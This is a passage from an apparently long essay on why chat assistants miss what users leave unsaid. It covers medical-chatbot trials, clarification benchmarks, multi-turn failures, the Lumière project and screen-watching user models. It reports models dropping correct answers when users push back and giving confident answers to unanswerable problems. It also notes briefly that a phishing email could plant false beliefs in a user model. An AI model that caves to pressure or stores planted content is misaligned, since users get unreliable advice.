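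But Nora has a way out that the copier's users lacked. She can write that she couldn't find a rear cover, and the assistant can tell her to pull the printer away from the wall. The women who said "We did that" after each line of the copier's instruction could say it only to each other. Her sentence also stays in the context window, so she doesn't have to repeat that she has wiped the rollers. Jean could have typed that the master copy was finished, and the next reply could have started from there. (A very long conversation can outgrow the context window, and the software then has to drop or shorten the older parts.)

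Nora still has to realise that the rear cover is worth mentioning. Her first message was also wrong, though she couldn't have known it, because she had checked only the front when she wrote that no paper was stuck. The copier could directly detect a few things about its own state but almost nothing about what its users believed. Nora's assistant has a fairly full account of what she believes about the printer but no access to the printer itself, whereas a friend in the room could have looked behind it.

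Her choice of words may also cause trouble. *Helping the Helper* (2026) collected diary entries from 27 people aged 60 to 87 about their problems with technology, and found that some of them used words that needed interpreting. One called voice commands "tongue", and others described a locked phone as the power going off and dark mode as the screen going dark. A relative holding the phone would see at once that it was locked, but an assistant given only the description might well give advice about a flat battery.

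### Why did it suggest that?

The copier's fourth column held the designer's reasons for each display. Nobody had written the assistant's reply before Nora asked. The model computed it from everything in the context window, using a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, so there is no designer's note explaining why the rollers came third.

A user can ask the assistant why it made a suggestion, and the answer will probably fit her question better than the copier's stock explanations fit its users' questions. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other reply, so the explanation may be good advice about printers and still not describe what led to the suggestion. Some products also show the model's working, or a summary of it, before the answer. This can help a user catch a wrong assumption, but it isn't guaranteed to be a complete account of how the model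 reached the answer.

Memory gives the assistant information that the user may have forgotten. If Nora once asked about the laser printer at her office, the assistant could use that when advising her about the inkjet at home. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply that used personal information, and she can open or correct them. But OpenAI warns that the sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers can leave things out. This is still better than the copier's status window, which users couldn't correct.

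### How people put their requests

Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, 2025) read 1,193 conversations from two public collections to find out what people ask of chatbots. They developed categories from 899 of these conversations and from earlier research, then tested them on the other 294. All 1,247 user messages in those 294 fitted the categories.

The taxonomy has 57 types of request, grouped into 14 strategies and six modes. Four of the modes cover what people come for: finding information, processing it, getting guidance or having a task done, and creating something new. Nora's message would count as a request to solve an error, which belongs with guidance and tasks. The other two modes are social interaction, such as politeness and expressions of feeling, and what the taxonomy calls meta-conversation, in which users manage the exchange itself by giving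 their background, assigning the assistant a role, or pointing out that a reply was wrong.

Meta-conversation is where a user would supply the missing parts of the left-hand column, so supplying them is extra work on top of the request. People don't seem to give themselves much room for it. In each batch that Shelby and colleagues describe, the median conversation had two user messages. Someone who leaves out an important fact at the start therefore often has one more message in which to mention it. (The test conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and people may well talk to assistants at greater length now.)

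Shelby and colleagues classify what a user observably asks for, because the same request can come from very different motives. They could do little else, because a chat log preserves only the middle two of Suchman's columns. From Nora's log, they could tell no better than the assistant that she had skipped a step. Suchman complained that a detective with a form for items bought would learn only about the items. The taxonomy is less limiting than that form because its categories came largely from the conversations themselves, but it can't recover what the user did away from the keyboard.

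In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 people who had asked chatbots about their health worried that they might omit a detail that would change the answer. One participant expected to end up in "a loop of rephrasing" if the chatbot misunderstood a question. Four drew on past visits to a clinic. One of them described the symptoms first, then when they began and how severe they were, because a doctor usually focuses on those.

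### Ten medical scenarios

The best test of how much this matters is a randomised trial that Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to the publisher's news release, carried by Scimex as *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what the person should do, such as call an ambulance or see a GP.

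The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

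The participants who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. In *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Mahdi told Science News that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it.

To find out why, the researchers read the transcripts of 30 conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls this a two-way communication breakdown. People often didn't know what information the models needed, and small changes in their wording could produce very different answers. They also had trouble telling good advice from bad when the answers mixed the two.

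So the drop of about 60 percentage points in identifying conditions reflects more than missing information. A participant could leave out the decisive symptom, mention it and get a poor answer, or get the right answer among several wrong ones and pick a wrong one. Thirty transcripts show that all three happen, but they can't show how much of the drop each problem caused.

Bean's participants were also acting out a case, with its details written down in front of them. In one way this made their job easier than a real patient's, since they could look up any symptom they had forgotten, though some still left things out. Real patients have to decide for themselves what counts as a symptom, but they can feel where it hurts, can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, and have a much stronger reason to be thorough.

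The three models all date from 2024, and today's assistants are far more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to how often people go wrong with a current assistant. The finding that people leave things out is less affected, because a better model doesn't by itself make its users better at deciding which symptoms to report. It could, however, make up for this by asking about symptoms they haven't mentioned.

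### Does the result hold up?

Later work supports the general concern but doesn't repeat the experiment. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The researchers used written cases rather than patients, so the errors can't come from patients who forgot to mention something. Some of them evidently come from how the model judges urgency even when it has the facts. The Oxford models showed a similar pattern when tested alone, naming the condition far more reliably than they chose what to do about it.

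OpenAI objected that a study of ChatGPT Health didn't reflect how people typically use the product. According to Advisory Board (2026), a spokesperson said it is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and so give more context. This is a fair complaint about testing an assistant on a single written case. But patients still have to supply the context, and the Oxford participants often failed to do so, even though they could also hold a conversation.

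*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap", roughly the difference between what a patient first reports and the tidy case that medical tests present to a model. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. They ask about the symptoms, how they began and what else has been going on, so a patient doesn't need to know in advance that chest pain, for example, matters. The paper cites a 1975 outpatient study in which the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

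Two other trials bear more directly on Bean's result. One, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, compared AI assistance with an ordinary internet search and finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Its results have apparently not been published yet. The other, at Lahore University of Management Sciences, is still recruiting, according to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*. It compares a standard chatbot with a new interface meant to deal with incomplete accounts of symptoms and misreading of the advice. If the new interface helps, that would be good evidence that the way people and models exchange information causes much of the trouble, though it would take further work to separate what users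 leave out from what they misread.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests a deeper reason why models might not make up for what patients omit. It argues that training on text teaches a model to extend what is present and not to register what is absent. I doubt the conclusion follows so directly. Models learn from text that includes medical interviews and textbooks in which doctors ask about things the patient hasn't mentioned, so a question about a missing fact can itself be the likely continuation. We have to test assistants on incomplete requests to find out whether they ask that question when Nora, or a man with a severe headache, has left something out.

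## Do chat assistants notice and repair misunderstandings?

The copier's program could not ask its users what they had done, but a chat assistant can ask Nora whether she looked behind the rear cover and change its advice if she objects. Researchers can use the written conversations to check how often assistants do this. Most published measurements cover models from 2023 to 2025.

### Who asks whom

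Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared three collections of English conversations. In WildChat and Bing Chat, people talked to OpenAI's models, while in MultiWOZ one person played the assistant for another. The researchers had a language model label each turn by what it contributed to grounding, such as asking for clarification or correcting a misunderstanding. On a small sample, these labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own.

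The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. Users also followed up on the last reply, for example by asking for a longer version, 15.6 times as often as the models followed up on users' messages. When a person played the assistant, users followed up only 1.7 times as often as that person did.

The threefold difference in clarification is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares users asking what a reply meant with assistants asking what a request meant, which are different tasks. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. But corrections and restated requests made up only about 7% of their users' turns, compared with about 23% of users' turns with a model. Even this comparison is rough, since the collections differ in other ways.

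The models often wrote more than the user had reasonably asked for instead of asking a question. They did this in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Burke's pump instructors tended to do this when they would get no reply, but the models' users could have answered a question.

Shaikh and colleagues also found that users were more likely to be dealing with a misunderstanding right after a turn in which they had dealt with one than at the start of a conversation. The chance rose from 12% to 30% in WildChat and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat. This doesn't show that the first misunderstanding caused the second. A badly described task would cause trouble throughout a conversation, and some users complain more readily than others. Still, an early correction is a useful warning of further trouble.

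To test models directly, the researchers built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict what the user would do next from the opening message alone, and kept the messages where its prediction was confident and correct. These include "I need to remove a heart" and "What causes tailbone pain?" A model passes if it asks a suitable question when the user turned out to need one, and otherwise just answers.

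The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and 2% of the others, roughly what a program that never asked a question would score.

That is a strict test. Many people who ask about tailbone pain would be content with a list of common causes. But the message about the heart could come from a cook or from someone editing a photograph, and a guess will probably waste a turn. The models could ask when told to. When the researchers used their predictions to prompt a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to ask a question, it scored 54%. (They built those predictions in the same way as the benchmark's own labels, though from separate data, which may flatter the result.)

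### One piece at a time

A model that doesn't ask for missing facts may still do well if the user supplies them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by taking tasks that models usually get right and splitting the instructions across several messages. In one of their problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time.

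A second language model played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The researchers did not tell the tested model that more information was coming. They used 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times with 15 models, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

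On average, scores fell by 39% from their level when the model got the whole instruction at once. Every model got worse. To check that the cutting itself hadn't done the damage, the researchers also gave models all the pieces together as a list, and the models did nearly as well as with the original wording. On four of the tasks, they tried two further arrangements with a pair of OpenAI models:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
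|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In the fourth row, GPT-4o had the same list of pieces by the last message as in the second row, but it scored 14 points lower. The only difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers, so something in that conversation lowered the score.

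Laban and colleagues think the harm comes largely from answering too soon. On the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The second figure may be too high because a correct answer ended the conversation. If they measured progress by the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always count as a late one. But scores also rose steadily across the earlier fifths, which this can't explain.

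The models also seemed to keep material from their earlier guesses, which would explain why even correct final programs were 27% longer when the instructions came in pieces than when they came in a single message. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

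Results also varied far more from one run to the next: a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to ask for a summary of everything she has said and paste it into a new conversation, as Laban and colleagues recommend.

Splitting a task into pieces isn't always harmful. When the researchers gave two models a German document to translate a couple of sentences at a time, scores hardly changed, because a new sentence seldom alters the translation of the one before it. In the snowball problem, the detail about melting changes the whole answer.

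Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because the simulated user never ran out of patience and always supplied every fact by the end. But a real user can say what is wrong with a bad answer, while the simulated one usually moved on to the next piece of information.

### Is this a garden path?

Suppose the model is first told only that Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour. Three hours is then the right answer. When the melting is added, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that still answers three hours, or adjusts the old calculation incorrectly, seems similar to the woman who loaded one page out of three and interpreted later events to fit her first account of the copier.

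But here the user has the facts and the machine has made the mistake. Suchman's explanation, that the evidence never reached the machine, doesn't fit this failure. The copier had no sensor that could detect the two missing pages, but the information about the melting snowballs is in the model's context window, in plain English, when it writes its last answer. The same model can use the facts when they come in a single list.

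The user also has a better chance of catching the error. The copier's displays fitted the woman's mistaken account almost perfectly, but when a chat reply gives "three hours" and shows the calculation, the user can see that it leaves out the melting. Noticing this depends on reading the reply closely, which is harder when the reply is a long program.

### "Are you sure?"

Early transcripts suggested that users could correct a chat assistant's misunderstanding by pointing it out, but not very dependably. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, tested this on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They wrote that they had dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke. The model took "it" to be the violin and offered sympathy, since violins are delicate. When they replied that they had meant the bottle, it apologised and described the accident correctly. When they wrote only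 that "the other thing" had broken and left small pieces of glass, it apologised again but now said that someone had dropped a bottle.

Pütz and Esposito also asked the model whether 9791 is prime, which it is, and the model said no. When asked "Are you sure?", it changed its answer to yes, and when asked whether it was now sure, it went back to no. They conclude that the person does the repairing and the model only benefits from it, getting things right by accident. A few conversations that they designed themselves, with one model, can't establish that in general. Their first correction of the violin story worked, and the model settled on the right answer about 9791 later in the conversation.

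Two years later, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, ran a much larger test. They gave 2,511 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable school maths problems to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, a small Mistral model and a version of DeepSeek-R1. One unanswerable problem is to find how many crayons Faye has if each of her rows contains minus six.

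Four of the five models solved at least 95% of the answerable problems. On the unanswerable ones, no model declined to give a number more than 45% of the time, and the DeepSeek model did so 18% of the time. The researchers had told the models to mark their final answer, which may have pushed them towards giving one. Many wrong answers still mentioned a problem with the question, including about 70% of Claude's and 53% of DeepSeek's, according to an automatic check that was right about three times in four. If those figures are right, Claude gave a number without any warning on roughly 18% of the unanswerable problems, and DeepSeek on about 38%.

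The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, and suggested 36 instead. GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers to the answerable problems, but also about three quarters of its wrong answers to the unanswerable ones. Claude kept 98% of its correct answers. When asked whether it was sure of a number it had given for an unanswerable problem, it withdrew the number in 34% to 46% of cases. When the user suggested 36, it withdrew its number in 13% of cases and gave a new wrong answer in 39%. The DeepSeek model gave up 31% to 43% of its correct answers to the answerable problems.

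A user who asks "Are you sure?" therefore learns something different from each model, and she is unlikely to know which kind of model she is using. The third challenge is the most worrying, because someone who has misunderstood something will often have a wrong answer to suggest.

Models also have trouble spotting signs of misunderstanding between other people. In *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues asked models to mark the points in recorded conversations where a listener signals trouble and the speaker fixes it. The models' labels agreed only weakly with human annotators' labels, particularly on the signals. Labelling a transcript differs from taking part in a conversation, but an assistant that misses such a signal has nothing to prompt it to start a repair.

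### What a fluent reply confirms

Between people, a fitting reply such as Barbara's answer about the car is good evidence of understanding. But a language model can produce a fitting reply to almost anything, including a problem about minus six crayons. Its reply shows that it has processed the user's words, but is only weak evidence that it has identified what she meant. Models also tend to begin by repeating the request or saying that they understand it, and Shaikh and colleagues found that they do this so often that it gives a false sense of understanding.

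The copier's users could take an unchanged display as a sign of a mistake. Chat users rarely have this advantage because the assistant almost always answers, as Nora's did after she skipped a step.

A reply can still expose a misunderstanding if it is specific enough. The remark that violins are delicate showed at once which object the model had picked, much as the patient's remark about her feet revealed her misunderstanding to the doctor. A reply that only repeated the user's words about small pieces of glass would have shown much less. Pütz and Esposito could also catch the error about 9791 because they already knew the answer, but most people who ask whether a number is prime don't.

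### Why training may discourage questions

Models that can ask clarifying questions when told to may seldom ask them otherwise because of how developers train them. After initial training on text, developers typically show people a conversation with several possible next replies, ask which is best, and train the model to favour the replies they choose. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't yet led to one. If someone asks about football, the answer may assume the wrong game, but a rater who makes the same assumption has no reason to mark it down.

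Their remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user answers it. They tried it on short factual questions, many of which have several acceptable answers depending on what the person meant:

1. Treat each acceptable answer as the one that a particular imaginary user wants.
2. Have the model write several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each clarifying question, have a second model write each user's reply, and then have the system answer each user.
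4. Score the clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and score the direct answer in the same way. If they tie, prefer the direct answer, so that needless questions earn nothing.
5. Train the model towards the higher-scoring responses.

They measured the result with F1, a score out of 100 that rises when a system gives the expected answers and falls when it gives others. Three small models trained by scoring questions on their consequences reached 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9. That was about five points higher than the 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 they reached when trained with a standard scorer that judges single replies. When they answered directly, they scored between 21 and 25.

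Part of the gain may be artificial, because the simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to want. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a failure if a user's reply contained that answer, but a reply could hint at it without stating it, and the training would favour the questions that drew out the best hints. Scores also rose on questions with only one right answer, from 25.4 to 38.3 for one model, though these had no ambiguity for a clarifying question to resolve. The researchers take this to mean that asking helps a model recover right answers in general, but hints could also explain it.

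These models also asked a question every time, which would soon annoy people. A version that could choose between asking and answering scored lower, between 24 and 29. For the one model with detailed results in the main text, this version told ambiguous questions from clear ones 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

Asking a clarifying question also helps only if the model then uses the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) trained two small models on conversations about company finances, some of them ambiguous. The models quickly got better at deciding when to ask, but their main remaining weakness was answering correctly once they had the missing information. Laban and colleagues found the same weakness when models received the facts without asking for them.

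Training can apparently reduce that weakness considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold off on answering while information was missing, then to answer at the last turn as they would have if everything had come in one message. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the piece-by-piece test rose from 44.7% to about 70%. *Found in Conversation* calls the problem largely fixable, though the test has only about a hundred instructions per task.

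A model trained like this might learn to wait until the end. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) presents a test that would catch this by labelling every turn according to whether the user has supplied enough to answer. In 21% of its conversations, the user does so before the end. Deciding what counted as enough was awkward even for simple sums and short programs. Eight people checked the conversations and found that the list of necessary facts often included ones that only confirmed what anybody would have assumed.

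### Do the older results still hold?

The newest models in the piece-by-piece experiment were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from the first half of 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. Tests from 2026 suggest that the problem remains, though they don't repeat that experiment on the latest models.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examines conversations in which users clarify a request, reject an answer or revise what they want. In four subject areas, leading models did worse in these conversations than when they received the equivalent request in a single message. In longer conversations, the gap sometimes persisted or grew.

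*ToolTurns* (2026) tests assistants that can use software tools by giving them an opening request and then two follow-ups that depend on the earlier conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, but its score fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell only 2.1 points, from 57.6%. Some of these declines may come from the scoring, because the program that judged the answers wasn't given the results of earlier tool use and so couldn't always trace information to its source.

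The six-point fall is much smaller than the 39% fall, but the tests measure different things. A *ToolTurns* follow-up is a new request, whereas Laban and colleagues held back part of the original request. The 39% figure may not apply to current assistants, but the newer scores don't show that the weakness has gone.

The 2% figure for clarifying questions is the most likely to be out of date. It comes from logs recorded before 2025, and a company can change how often its assistant asks by rewriting the instructions it places before every conversation. The GPT-3.5 transcripts are now mainly of historical interest. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than a year old when Lachenmaier and colleagues published their results, and it often switched to a new wrong answer when a user suggested one.

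## Does giving the machine more to see remove the asymmetry?

An assistant that seldom asks questions might have less need to ask them if it could watch what the user was doing. Researchers began in the 1990s by recording menu choices and mouse movements, and can now give a language model screenshots of almost everything a person does on a computer. This gives the machine some of what Suchman recorded in her left-hand column. It has made machines better at guessing what people are doing, though users often can't see the guesses. Meanwhile, programs that act on a user's behalf have created the opposite problem, because the user may not see what the program is doing.

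### Experts at the keyhole

In 1993, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research started the Lumière project, which aimed to infer from people's actions what they were trying to do and whether they needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a study of how hard this would be for a person. Participants with varying experience of the Excel spreadsheet program worked through tasks after being told that an experimental help system would track their activity and sometimes offer advice on a second monitor. In fact, human experts in another room typed the advice. They could see the participant's screen, typing and mouse movements, but they couldn't hear her, and nobody had told them what the tasks were.

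Horvitz and colleagues called this watching through the "keyhole" of the interface, as Suchman had. The experts had a far wider view than the copier did, and they knew Excel well. They could work out what participants wanted, but usually with some uncertainty, and sometimes only after a period of confusion.

Participants read wrong advice carefully and often took it seriously, although they knew the system was experimental. If the expert guessed wrong, the participant might try the feature the advice described. The expert would then see her using it, conclude that the guess had been right, and send more advice along the same lines. Unlike the copier's garden paths, which began with a user's mistake, this one began with a mistake by the helper that the user's cooperation then hid.

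The Lego directors behind the barrier could talk to their builders but not see the blocks, and they made few mistakes. The Excel experts had a good view but no conversation, and they made a kind of mistake that one question would have prevented. Horvitz and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the two studies can't be compared directly. As the experts improved with practice, they offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps, and began with a condition such as "if you are trying to do x". This wording shows the user what the expert has guessed, so she can ignore the advice if the guess is wrong.

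### From Lumière to the paperclip

The researchers used the study to list signs that someone might need help, such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action, or pausing after a burst of activity. No sign is conclusive, since a person may pause because she is stuck or because the phone rang. Lumière handled this with a Bayesian network, a model that stores how likely each sign is under different circumstances and uses those probabilities to calculate how likely each circumstance is, given the signs.

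This example uses Lumière's method with invented numbers. Suppose 10 users in 100 would welcome help at a given moment, and that 60% of those 10 are pausing, along with 20% of the other 90. Of the 24 people pausing, 6 want help, so a pause raises the chance that a user wants help from 10% to 25%. A recent search through the menus would raise it further. Lumière also gave less weight to older actions, because they are weaker evidence of what the user is doing now.

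To collect the signs, Excel's developers had to make a special version that reported menu visits, selections and some mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then wrote a small programming language to combine these events into patterns such as "menu surfing". Their prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. In one example, a user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, and a small window offered help. The window appeared when the estimated chance that she wanted help passed a threshold she could adjust. If she ignored it, it displayed a brief apology and disappeared.

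In January 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière, the Office Assistant, which most people remember as an animated paperclip. It covered thousands of possible goals but used much less evidence about each. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting record of a user's skills and considered only a few simple, recent actions. If the user typed a question, it ignored what she had just been doing. It also didn't calculate whether she would welcome an interruption, and it gave the results of its inference only when she asked. So the interruptions that made the paperclip notorious evidently didn't come from Lumière's estimate of whether someone wanted help.

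The Office Assistant is poor evidence against watching users, because it hardly watched them. The earlier study with human experts is stronger evidence, because even better software would still have had to guess users' goals. Horvitz and colleagues noted that a program could ask people about their goals, and they had experimented with calculating which unknown fact would be most useful to learn. But the Excel prototype only watched users and waited for their questions.

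### Is context a list of facts?

Around 2000, other researchers were extending the idea from software to rooms, buildings and portable devices. They called it context-aware computing. A program would detect things like where someone was and who was nearby, and adjust what it did. Some of these researchers cited Suchman in support, since she had argued that action depends on circumstances. It seemed to follow that computers needed more information about those circumstances.

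Bellotti and Edwards, two researchers at Suchman's own laboratory, disagreed. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), they argue that some human aspects of a situation can't be sensed or even inferred. A thermostat can measure a room's temperature but not whether the room is too hot, which depends on who is in it, whether they have just come back from a jog, and what the other people in the house will put up with. Asking users to keep the system informed doesn't solve the problem either, because people often forget to update a computer's record of whether they are free to talk.

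Their remedy was to make systems intelligible. A system that acts on an inference should be able to show people what it has inferred, on what basis, and what it is doing about it. An ordinary thermostat does a little of this by displaying the temperature it is set to reach. If the room is hot and the setting is reasonable, the owner can tell that something has broken. A hidden thermostat might control the temperature just as well, but its owner would not know what to do when it failed.

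The claim that such things can't be inferred was too strong. A program with access to someone's running app could make a decent guess that she would like the room cooler. But the case for intelligibility doesn't depend on that claim, because a system that guesses well most of the time still needs to let people catch its wrong guesses. The copier's status window only partly allowed this.

Dourish, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), made a deeper objection. He thought that engineers who cited Suchman had missed her point. They treated context as a set of facts surrounding an activity, and he found four assumptions in that view, each of which he rejected:

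| What engineers assumed | What Dourish proposed |
|---|---|
| Context is information that a program can store | Something is context only in relation to a particular activity |
| Designers can decide beforehand what counts as context | What counts changes as the activity goes on |
| The same things matter every time | What matters is particular to each occasion |
| An activity takes place inside a separate context | The activity itself produces the context |

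Dourish's example is two people discussing a book. Their location is in the background until one of them says it is too public for this conversation, and then it becomes the subject. Nobody could have settled in advance whether the location was relevant. Dourish therefore sees context as something people do, which exists only when they recognise it together.

Jean's copying job supports his argument. The bound original mattered in the first half and misled the program in the second, although the book hadn't changed, so pointing more sensors at the book wouldn't have helped.

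### A model of a person, built from screenshots

Context-aware systems needed a designer to choose the sensors and decide what each reading meant. Language models can interpret almost any text or image, so a designer no longer has to make all those choices beforehand. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses this ability to compile a description of a person from whatever appears on her screen.

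The description, which they call a general user model, is a growing list of statements in plain English, each with a confidence score. The program builds it like this:

1. When the user types or clicks, take a screenshot. A model that can process images writes down what changed and what she appears to be doing.
2. Check whether she would object to the program keeping this. If so, discard it.
3. Have a language model write statements about her, with its reasons, a confidence score from 1 to 10, and an estimate of how quickly each will go out of date.
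4. Search the existing list for related statements, favouring recent ones.
5. Rewrite the old statements in the light of the new ones, and adjust the confidence.

Shaikh's own list shows the last step. The program had recorded, with a confidence of 6, that he looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After recording that he had also sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it merged the two entries into a statement that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, with a confidence of 10.

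In the paper's example, an ordinary chat assistant has to ask which section a user means if she types only "help me with this section". With the user model, it also receives the draft on her screen, the papers she has been reading and her supervisor's comments, so it can start on a paragraph straight away.

The researchers also built an assistant, Gumbo, that makes suggestions without waiting for a request. To decide when to interrupt, it uses a rule Horvitz had proposed earlier. Let P be the chance that the user would value the suggestion, B the benefit if she does, F the harm of a needless interruption, and M the harm of staying silent about something useful. On average, interrupting is worth P × B − (1 − P) × F, and staying silent is worth −P × M. Interrupting is therefore better when P is greater than F ÷ (B + F + M). If B were 6, F were 3 and M were 1, Gumbo would interrupt when P was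 above 30%. A language model estimates all four numbers from what the program has recorded about the user. Too many suggestions still got through, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute.

### How good was the description?

In the first test, 18 people each gave the program their last 200 emails, then judged a sample of its statements and rated 76% accurate. Two simpler versions, without the steps that search and revise earlier statements, did about as well, at 73% and 74%. The full version's advantage was in its confidence scores, as all its statements with the top score were correct.

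Shaikh and colleagues evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. The full version scored 0.17, and the version that could revise statements but not search for them scored 0.36. A program that attached 76% to every statement would have scored about 0.18, only slightly worse than the full version.

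In the second test, which was closer to real use, five people ran Gumbo for five days while it recorded their screens. They judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate, but the Brier score for its confidence was 0.28, worse than the roughly 0.17 it would have gotten by assigning 79% to every statement. Most of the error came from confidence scores that were too low, which is safer than scores that are too high. Still, the scores would have given users little help in deciding which statements to check.

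Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions strong or excellent. One participant received a plan for moving across the country that took account of her roommate, her budget and her worries about the move. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Others came after the participant had already done what Gumbo suggested. The study had only five participants, all acquaintances of the researchers or of the researchers' acquaintances, so these proportions are weak evidence of how the public would fare.

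Participants could easily explain why the program had recorded where they worked. When it recorded that one was unhappy with his or her job, or that another was struggling with bugs, they agreed that the statement was correct but found it harder to tell what had led to it. One participant said the program should ask when its confidence was low. Gumbo had assumed that this participant knew PowerPoint, and its suggestion would have been more welcome if it had asked first.

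A program that watches the screen also escapes only some of Dourish's objections. Nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as context, and the program selects different statements for different requests. But it still treats context as information about the user, collected while she does something else. In Dourish's sense, she and the program haven't recognised anything together until she reads a statement and accepts or corrects it. Gumbo has a page where she can do that, but the list grows all day and is a lot to read. Shaikh and colleagues cite Dourish when they admit that the screen is "a narrow proxy for context". One participant kept wishing that the program could record what happened on their phone.

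Screenshots would not have solved Nora's printer problem either. They would have shown her looking up the price of a new printer, but not the wall behind the old one. A camera might have helped. By 2025, the ChatGPT and Gemini phone apps let users share a live camera view or their screen during a voice conversation. But the user has to start the sharing, so Nora would have had to think of pointing her phone behind the printer.

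### The price of being watched

A person helping at the copier sees a user's mistakes and usually forgets them. A program that records the screen collects bank details, private messages and other people's names. Shaikh and colleagues used models they could run on servers they controlled, kept the finished statements on participants' own computers, and switched off Gumbo's outside tools by default.

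The program's second step does the filtering by identifying what kind of information is involved, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then comparing this with how the user has shared such information before. For example, someone who discusses money only with a spouse probably doesn't want the program to store a banking password. The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared in ways that fit the setting it came from.

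Seven of the 180 statements that participants reviewed from the full version still broke their expectations. Three of the seven were about one person, who explained that the program had treated a phishing email as evidence of that person's interests. Someone could exploit this by sending messages designed to plant false statements. In the screen study, the filter also let through sensitive topics because a participant had discussed them with other people. That participant wanted the program to follow a stricter standard than friends do. The filter relies on the program's existing description of the user, so a mistaken description can also weaken the user's protection.

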